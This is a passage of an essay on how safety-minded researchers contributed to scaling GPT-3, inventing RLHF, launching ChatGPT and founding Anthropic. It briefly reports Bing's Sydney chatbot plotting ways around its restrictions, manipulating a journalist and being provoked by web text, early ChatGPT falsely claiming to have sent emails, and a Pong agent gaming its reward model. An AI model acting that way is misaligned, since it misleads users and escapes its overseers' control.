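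One reason Amodei gave Hao in 2019 for scaling up language models was that he wanted one "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about values. Safety researchers who wanted to teach an AI what people prefer needed a model that could understand what it was being taught, and GPT-1 could not. This was a sound argument for building a model good enough for the experiments, because methods tested only on weak models may fail on strong ones. But it is hard to see why those experiments needed a model a hundred times bigger than GPT-2.

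According to Hao, Amodei justified the larger step differently. He accepted that scaling would make the dangers of GPT-2 worse, and argued that OpenAI should therefore scale as fast as possible without releasing the result at once. A large enough lead, he thought, would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before anyone else caught up. OpenAI had already held back a model once, keeping the full GPT-2 private for nine months in 2019. In a conversation that Anthropic published, one of its founders fondly remembered the GPT-2 launch as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing".

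A lead gives a company time for safety work only if it keeps its methods secret and does not rush to sell. OpenAI published both the scaling laws and a long description of GPT-3, and began offering customers access in June 2020. Amodei was not solely to blame. Hao reports that he and others felt Altman had manoeuvred them into accepting the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's deployment, but Amodei's team wrote the papers. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020. When rivals matched GPT-3 the following year, the people who had wanted to use the lead for safety work therefore no longer controlled it.

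Members of the team also believed that someone else would soon build such models anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about the lead, because if others were about to build them, OpenAI had hardly any lead. A lead of a year would mean that GPT-3 arrived about a year sooner than it would have without OpenAI. Both arguments can be true only if the lead was fairly short, and a short lead would have left little time for safety research.

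Christiano remembers another common argument at OpenAI, about "hardware overhang". Chips get cheaper every year whether or not anyone trains big models on them. If developers held back, they might eventually start using a huge stock of cheap chips all at once, and AI would improve too abruptly for anyone to respond. Building big models early would make progress more gradual. In hindsight Christiano thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that it did more good than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. Critics answer that demand from AI companies also led Nvidia to make more and better chips, so early scaling added to the stock it was supposed to use up. The spending after ChatGPT makes this a serious objection, though nobody has measured how the two effects compare.

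### Whether anyone else would have paid

Branwen made the best contemporary case that OpenAI's decision mattered. In August 2020, nearly three months after GPT-3, he argued on LessWrong that large-scale AI research needs resources multiplied by fanaticism, so a company with ample resources can still fail if it lacks fanaticism. His example was AlexNet. Plenty of companies could have afforded to train such a network years or even decades earlier, he wrote, but no researchers were fanatical enough to try until the cost fell to about $1,000. He saw the same reluctance at Google and DeepMind, and still argued in 2021 that nobody with enough money truly believed in scaling.

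Hao's reporting supports this. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Hao writes that the company's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders were not interested, and its researchers had to scrape together their own chips. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion to build something without explaining exactly what it would be good for. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not commit such sums until after ChatGPT.

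She also says that OpenAI's safety researchers directly influenced DeepMind, a rival. Irving moved there in October 2019 and circulated a memo, originally written at OpenAI, on the benefits of scaling language models. DeepMind gave the work more resources after GPT-3 came out.

One argument against a large speed-up is that Google was also building large language models. Its researchers invented the transformer, and in October 2018 they published BERT, a language model nearly three times the size of GPT-1. A year later Google was using BERT in its search engine, so it had a commercial reason to improve such models. Brown and colleagues cite two earlier Google language models, one from 2016 with more than a billion parameters and one from 2017 with about 100 billion. The second used only a small part of its network for each word, so it needed far less computing than its size suggests.

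Other companies were making ordinary transformers bigger too.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.1 |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 |
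| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 |

Google's T5 had used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3, so Google was not far behind OpenAI. Scaling laws were also known outside OpenAI. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found in 2017 that the error of several kinds of network, including language models, followed power laws, and a group at MIT published similar formulas in 2019. Kaplan and colleagues cite both. Someone would surely have extended this work to transformers within a year or two.

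Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not depend on the safety argument. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months just to reproduce BERT. The email, which became public in an antitrust case against Google, suggests that Microsoft would have spent heavily on large models even if it had not funded OpenAI. But the work of Amodei's team helped OpenAI get the money. Hao reports that Gates was the last holdout and that an enlarged GPT-2 won him over just enough in April 2019.

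The table allows a rough estimate of when somebody else would have built a model the size of GPT-3. From BERT to Turing-NLG, the largest ordinary transformer grew fiftyfold in 16 months, doubling about every three months. At that pace, somebody else would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of November 2020, six months after OpenAI did. But growth had already slowed. Microsoft's model was twice the size of Nvidia's, which came out six months earlier. At that rate, it would have taken until October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI.

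Both figures are probably too low for OpenAI as a whole. Nvidia copied GPT-2's design for its largest model, so the trend already includes OpenAI's influence. Huawei took 11 months to produce a model of GPT-3's size, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs took 15, even though both could read OpenAI's paper. Without it, they would have known less about what to build and had less reason to pay for it. But the price of compute was falling, and a company that cared only about better search results would still have wanted a bigger model each year. If OpenAI had never worked on language, the delay would probably have been about one to two and a half years.

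The share due to Amodei's team is smaller. If its members had refused to scale GPT-2, OpenAI would still have had Radford and Sutskever, a working method, a new supercomputer and a chief executive who wanted to take big risks. It would probably have scaled more gradually, as other researchers there proposed, perhaps reaching 20 or 50 billion parameters in 2020 and producing GPT-3 about six to twelve months late. If the deal with Microsoft had also failed or shrunk, the delay could have been longer.

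Delaying GPT-3 by a year would not have delayed everything after it by a year. Developers who started later would have had cheaper chips and might have caught up quickly, and they might not have repeated OpenAI's mistake of training GPT-3 on too little text. Critics in the AI-safety community who guess that OpenAI brought forward products like ChatGPT by "at least a few years" seem to assume that nobody would have made up the lost time. They are right that the team made a choice, and that "someone else will do it" was much less certain in 2019 than the team thought.

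Branwen was only half right about OpenAI's rivals. By the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, four companies or partnerships had built models larger than GPT-3, which also counts against Hao's claim that the others waited for ChatGPT. But none of these models was even four times the size of GPT-3, whereas OpenAI had just made a hundredfold jump. The rest of the industry was willing to follow and spend steadily, but not to make a jump that large.

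The argument on LessWrong was partly about how much a delay of this length matters. Branwen's opponent thought that other companies would reach the same capabilities one paper at a time, at most a few years later, and that getting a dangerous model in 2026 instead of 2024 would make no real difference to safety research. Branwen replied that for people who expected AGI within a decade or so, a few years was a large part of the time left. He was surely right about that, and the people at OpenAI who had short timelines had particular reason to agree.

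### EleutherAI's open models

In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI, a volunteer collective with ties to the rationalist community. Its members worked through a public chat server and wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling access to, and make their version available to everyone.

EleutherAI's founders had stronger links to AI safety than most people at OpenAI. As a student in 2019, Leahy tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere persuaded him that withholding it would set a good precedent for more dangerous models. Gao wrote for the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical safety research, and later joined OpenAI to work on safety. Leahy and Black co-founded Conjecture, an AI-safety company, in 2022.

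EleutherAI's first major product was the Pile, a free collection of about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. It then released models that anyone could download, with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion that June and 20 billion in February 2022. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power. Leahy argued that rich companies could already build such models, so keeping EleutherAI's private would mainly shut out independent safety researchers, who need to look inside a model to study it.

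This argument was reasonable for models so far behind the leading ones. Even the largest had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and came almost two years later, so it can hardly have sped up the most capable systems. The Pile had more influence, because Microsoft and Nvidia used parts of it to train their 530-billion-parameter model, and Meta also used parts of it. These companies could have collected the text themselves, probably within a few months. EleutherAI did more for people without such resources, who got models they could examine and modify perhaps a year sooner than they otherwise would have.

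## Training from human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

GPT-3 was very capable, but it was hard to use for people who didn't know how to prompt it. OpenAI mainly addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which its safety researchers had developed for their own work. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, brought a model trained this way to a mass audience. Of all the technical work by people close to the rationalists, RLHF has the most obvious place in a famous product. Paul Christiano, who led the early research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, have argued publicly about how much RLHF sped up AI.

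### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. A video game supplies one in its score, but nobody has a good formula for scrambling an egg. With a poor formula, the program will push up its reward and miss the point of the task, which is one of the failures that AI-safety researchers worry about. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got the reward from people's judgements instead. The six authors included Amodei and Legg. Their method runs three processes at once:

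1. The program acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and its scores become the reward in step 1.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are A and B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way. The reward model is trained with the same −log *p* penalty as a language model, but *p* is the probability it gave to the person's choice instead of to the next word.

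The researchers tested this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, without giving the program the true reward. After 700 human comparisons for each task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the program beat a standard method trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level.

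Each comparison took a person only three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

The method failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model gave this behaviour a high score, though no person would have chosen it. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

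### Who invented it

Christiano and his co-authors credited earlier work for the basic idea. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and others, and that they based their way of asking for comparisons closely on a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had published TAMER, a system that learned a reward from a human trainer. The formula for turning scores into choices dates from 1952. These earlier researchers were academics working on robotics, machine learning and statistics, and the idea did not depend on fear of superintelligence.

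The new paper's contribution was to apply the method at a larger scale. Akrour's robots had four ways of moving and relied on features that researchers had chosen by hand, while the 2017 robots had dozens and used deep neural networks. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He had first written about the approach in 2015. He considered using artificial feedback for the OpenAI project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

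Christiano intended RLHF as a first step. People cannot reliably judge the work of a machine much smarter than they are, so he hoped to move on to methods in which AI systems help them judge it. Those methods, like RLHF, would need a model that could learn from costly human evaluations, and nobody had shown that the simplest version worked.

Christiano also wanted to use language from the start. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype on an older kind of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which got its first results with language models in 2019. That year Amodei said he wanted a model that could learn from feedback. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and it produced a polished version of the method for summarising text. By then academics had also tried human feedback on translation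 and dialogue, but OpenAI's safety researchers did the most to turn it into a method a company could use.

### A small model that people preferred

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the full range of things customers asked of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT. Training had three steps:

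1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher scores.

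The last step penalized the model for straying too far from the supervised model's word choices. Without this penalty, a language model can end up like the program playing Pong, producing poorly written text that still gets high scores.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should have come from text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

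The small model was much better at recognising instructions, though it had not learned more than the large one. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the code, though not quite correctly. It also sometimes answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation.

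Reinforcement learning seems to account for roughly half of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, and imitating good answers for the rest. The full-sized InstructGPT beat a model that had only had the supervised training about 73% of the time, and it beat GPT-3 85% of the time. On the rating scale that the reward model uses, those win rates are leads of about 1 point and 1.7 points, which would give reinforcement learning a little over half the total gain. The estimate is only approximate because leads on this scale do not add up exactly in practice.

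The extra training also took little compute. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, more work of this kind was a better investment than a larger model. Christiano co-wrote the paper, and its conclusion is in tension with his later argument that RLHF had little commercial importance.

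### A low-key launch

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT, but on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had finished its pretraining early in 2022. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had invented the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for both systems, led the project.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in August, so staff already had a much stronger model to be excited about. Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million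 people signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

Schulman thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it made things up slightly less often, and people showed each other what to do with it. He did not attribute its success to a leap in ability. RLHF was only one of the reasons it was easy to use, since it was also free and had a simple web page.

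### Ten billion dollars, or a few days

Christiano published his defence of the RLHF research two months after ChatGPT launched. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka replied in the comments that he was very confused, because RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and the most successful AI product ever. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF.

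Christiano at first found the figure totally unreasonable. He thought that if every important event in AI got credit on that scale, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection because independent effects partly cancel. A hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

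They came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. Christiano was then probably happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5%, but thought it would make little difference to when AGI arrived.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably accepts this, as 2–5% of the total |
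| How much sooner AGI comes because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Part played by RLHF | At least half of ChatGPT's impact | Small; training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect |
| How much sooner AGI comes because of Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | No figure | A few days |

Christiano added the last estimate in a footnote long afterwards and called it a wild guess. It covers his work on early language models as well as RLHF. He thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, though not in the top ten, and that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

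The weeks in the table follow fairly directly from the percentages. If progress were proportional to investment, an extra 2 to 5% for one year would save one to two and a half weeks. Christiano's figure for a single year was under a week, because extra money brings diminishing returns, but he also allowed for other effects of the release. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives three to 20 weeks, which includes Habryka's range. Most of their disagreement about ChatGPT therefore comes from that multiplier, which Habryka said was very uncertain.

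The result also depends on the total spending assumed. Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that large companies could not hire and build fast enough to spend hundreds of billions in a year, and suggested about $50 billion for the main ones. If that is the relevant total, $10 billion was a 20% increase, and the same proportional calculation gives about ten weeks.

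Christiano suggested asking how much spending happened earlier than it otherwise would have, and how much earlier, which seems the better approach. Companies are on course to spend $650 to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by one month, it added more than $50 billion to their total spending by the end of that year. So Habryka's estimate of $10 billion may well be too low in the long run, even if Christiano's estimate of four weeks is right.

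### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Both men looked for evidence in OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers. It had used a reward model and reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small conversational tests and noticed the improvement in ChatGPT on its first day. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

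This comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because both models learned from it. The answers that text-davinci-002 imitated included the outputs from OpenAI's models that human reviewers had rated highest. The two models differed in how they used people's ratings, and perhaps also in their pretraining data. A modest gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning was not essential, but it does not show how well OpenAI could have done without any ratings.

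Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally provided a better test. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users soon found that the chatbot was also called Sydney. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* recalls that it argued with people, plotted ways around its restrictions and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. Commenting on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern Branwen guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and he later marked the guess as confirmed. Habryka thought Sydney showed what the next best method after RLHF produced, and he called the result "economically unviable".

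But Microsoft had done the tuning badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, a chatbot trained without RLHF, did not. It also read live web pages, where users could post text to provoke it. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training. Sydney shows that a stronger model with poor tuning can be a worse product than a weaker one with good tuning, but not how much of the difference was due to RLHF.

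One commenter suggested that supervised training may be nearly as good as RLHF at producing good replies but much worse at preventing bad ones, which fits both cases. An enthusiast comparing the best answers from two models would see little difference, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its name would care a great deal about preventing bad replies.

Schulman's account favours Christiano, with a qualification. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a podcast interview from May 2024, he said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. They would have needed several rounds of editing the model's own answers and training it on the results. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. One reason, which OpenAI had given in its launch post, is that the ideal answer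 depends on what the model knows, and the person writing the example knows different things. A model trained to imitate confident answers to questions it cannot answer learns to make answers up.

Some faults took very little data to fix. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model admitting it couldn't do such things were enough to stop this, and that it also stopped making similar claims about abilities the examples had not covered.

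Later experiments gave mixed evidence. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that they had tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons, raters found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003. This was not a like-for-like comparison, because LIMA's underlying model had trained on far more text than GPT-3, but it is good evidence that a strong model needs little further training to become a useful assistant. Two months later, another Meta team reported on Llama 2, its family of chat models. Many on the team had at first preferred supervised examples, and reinforcement learning had seemed obscure and unstable to people in their field, but it proved highly effective and saved time and money.

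Developers have since found ways to do without parts of the original method. In 2023 Stanford researchers showed how to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Companies now also have AI systems make many of the comparisons, a possibility Christiano says he and his colleagues had discussed. Reinforcement learning has become more important to language models since ChatGPT, but human raters play a smaller part in it. The reasoning models that came later get much of their reward from programs that check whether an answer is correct or code runs.

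Habryka was right that RLHF made a better product than the alternatives people were using in 2022, though a determined team could have made one nearly as good without it, as Christiano argued.

### Whether Schulman's team would have built it anyway

Christiano thought someone else would probably have used RLHF. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, had specialised in reinforcement learning since graduate school. Christiano believed that Schulman turned to language because GPT-3 was so good, and that he would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally effective. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

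Schulman's interviews make Habryka's second point look unlikely. Schulman told Manke that an AI takeover was "quite unlikely", and that some of the arguments for the danger were a little far-fetched. He had joined OpenAI because it was ambitious and he could talk about AGI there. It is hard to imagine him giving up the most promising use of his speciality to slow down the industry.

The same interview also supports Habryka, though. Schulman named the 2017 paper as the first version that resembled what OpenAI does now, and said he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training, after the safety team had used the method for summarising. He could have invented his own version, but the safety team had already spent three years on the method and built the software for running it on language models.

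Habryka also pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was two and a half years, which makes the other companies look even slower. However, GPT-3.5, the model that made ChatGPT good enough, had existed for less than a year by then. Google had LaMDA and an earlier chatbot, Meena, but according to Schulman they mostly played characters for fun and could not do things like help a programmer tidy up code.

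Google researchers had also tried supervised training alone, tuning a model on a large collection of existing language tests rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on that collection, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time. The tests mostly involved classifying text and answering short questions, while OpenAI's customers mainly wanted help with writing and ideas. So in 2021 supervised training, the obvious alternative, was clearly worse, but a company could have fixed it by collecting better examples, without a new theory of training.

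Schulman said in a later interview, excerpted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, that with full hindsight a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field lacked ideas and conviction more than computers, which makes the people who supplied the ideas more important. But nobody had that hindsight at the time, and most of what such a team would have needed to know was about pretraining, where Radford and Sutskever had led the way.

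Christiano thinks critics are wrong to focus on RLHF, and wrote that the strongest case against safety researchers concerns their help in training large language models. He also conceded that the next steps after RLHF, in which AI helps people judge AI, became useful later than he had expected. He had thought these methods would start working on quite small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. So safety researchers would have lost less than he had thought by waiting for others to develop RLHF.

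### What the release changed

Before ChatGPT, most people did not know how good language models had become. Christiano thought this explained the reaction to ChatGPT, and that people would have found out anyway by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka was more worried about the consequences of the reaction. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI laboratories, that a race between them would draw in more companies, and that regulation would become harder.

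Karen Hao's account of how ChatGPT frightened Google's leaders supports Habryka. But other things also pushed companies forward that autumn. Willison (2025) quotes an account in which OpenAI changed course and decided on the launch in November, partly because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already caused a surge of interest in AI.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before it launched ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have made GPT-4 arrive sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same rush by itself, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by at most 15 weeks. In that case it brought AI progress forward by less, since much of the work was going ahead anyway, and Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks looks too high.

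He could reply that GPT-4 might not have had the same effect. Schulman told Patel that when his colleagues first tuned GPT-4 to follow instructions, they were so excited that they forgot about chat for a while. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to software developers, as it had GPT-3, and the public might not have noticed for most of another year. But Microsoft wanted the model in a search engine, where millions of people would have used it, and its chatbot, Sydney, became famous within days.

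A reasonable guess is that the release of ChatGPT sped up the models that came after GPT-4 by one to two months. The safety researchers were responsible for only part of that speedup. If they had never worked on human feedback, Schulman's team or another company would probably have produced a popular chatbot a few months later, using several rounds of supervised training or its own version of RLHF. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have finished pretraining about when they did, because their pretraining did not depend on human feedback.

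## Anthropic's founders, investors and staff

Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him announced their own company, Anthropic, in May 2021. It has closer ties to the rationalists and their allies than any other company that trains leading models. People who feared AI founded it, supplied most of its early money and took many of its first jobs. In September 2026, Duncan called Anthropic one of the two premier AI labs in the United States. By then, some of these people were telling the public that the industry might kill everyone.

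### The founders' ties to the movement

At least eleven people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) said they had worked on GPT-3, the scaling laws, human feedback and interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. The company planned "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could understand and steer, so it meant to build big models from the start.

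Of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei has the longest record in effective altruism. He met Yudkowsky in 2013, advised Open Philanthropy, and was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income to charity. Daniela Amodei married Holden Karnofsky. Some of the other founders, such as Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, had looser ties.

The company has since distanced itself from the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. A post on the EA Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, objected that the company could just say that EA principles motivate many of its people. Its author suspected that Anthropic was avoiding a brand with bad associations, and thought it foolish to be evasive about things anyone could check. A person can honestly drop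 a label, but the criticism has merit because the company's connections to the movement go well beyond one marriage.

| Person | Earlier role | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | Member of staff from 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Director of MIRI, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy | Board member until 2024 |
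| Paul Christiano | Adviser to Open Philanthropy, safety researcher at OpenAI | Trustee, 2023 to 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | Researcher at MIRI | Head of alignment science |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher at Open Philanthropy | Works on Claude's guiding principles |

Three of the five people at the 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy are in this table. Amodei and Karnofsky came to favour an alternative, studying the safety of neural networks by building them, which is roughly what Anthropic does. Yudkowsky never joined this effort and thinks companies like Anthropic should not exist. Muehlhauser and Hubinger had worked for MIRI, so they belong to the community's core on any definition.

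### The first $704 million

Jaan Tallinn, who had owned a small part of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. AI Business named four other investors: Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Open Philanthropy; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation close to EA; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and James McClave of Infotech. Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest.

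The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then EA's most famous donor, led the round. Anthropic also listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh as investors, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares, which was 86% of the round and 71% of everything Anthropic had raised.

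FTX collapsed that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' deposits, and in 2024 FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. He had supplied most of Anthropic's early money but had no say in how the company used it.

Ordinary investors soon put in far more. Google and Amazon invested billions, and an investor database's entry, *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021*, lists total funding of $114.9 billion and a highest valuation of $380 billion, as of about April 2026. The first two rounds make up 0.6% of that funding. By the summer Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on coding tools and preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale in history. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported in November that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges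 existential risks from AI.

### Routes into the labs

80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the EA movement, has for years pointed people towards AI companies. Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) oversimplifies the charity's advice as taking a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic and changing things from within. Goertzel is an AI researcher who once directed research at the Singularity Institute and is now hostile to the movement. The charity's job board limits its Anthropic listings to roles with some connection to safety, but the limit is loose. One LessWrong reader pointed to a job in "alignment fine-tuning", which trains models to behave well and so also makes them easier to sell. He could not see how the job would help the world except by making Anthropic stronger.

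Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, remembers the co-head of a hardware start-up, Fathom Radiant, looking for engineers at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. The start-up was building a supercomputer with fibre-optic connections and talked of offering safety researchers cheap access. Engineers at the conference were therefore hearing that they could do good by building faster hardware for AI. Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic, had advised Fathom Radiant while he was at OpenAI, and its head of legal and operations later became Anthropic's director of operations. Ellen guesses that the start-up went on to offer Anthropic cheap computing, but the supercomputer seems to have failed.

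Anthropic also hired people from the funders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after nearly seven years, to join Anthropic. He had led a team that examined the funder's main beliefs about AI, which someone had summarised early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His new job was to help write the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have.

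It is hard to say how many staff at the labs came by such routes, and the answer must differ by year. A small movement could easily supply a good part of a company with 40 employees, but not of one with thousands. In 2025 Carlsmith had the impression that he worried about AI escaping human control substantially more than the typical person at Anthropic, among leaders and staff alike. But he also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was "sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". Both can be true if a large part of the safety community works at Anthropic but makes up only a modest part of its staff.

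Counting employees with links to the movement would also exaggerate its influence, because the labs and the rationalists recruit from the same pool. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation caused an uproar in 2026, competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of his teammates later worked at AI labs, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Companies that pay very well for mathematical talent would have found some of these people without help from a careers charity. A useful survey would have to ask staff what they would have done without the movement.

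### Ellen's case against the company

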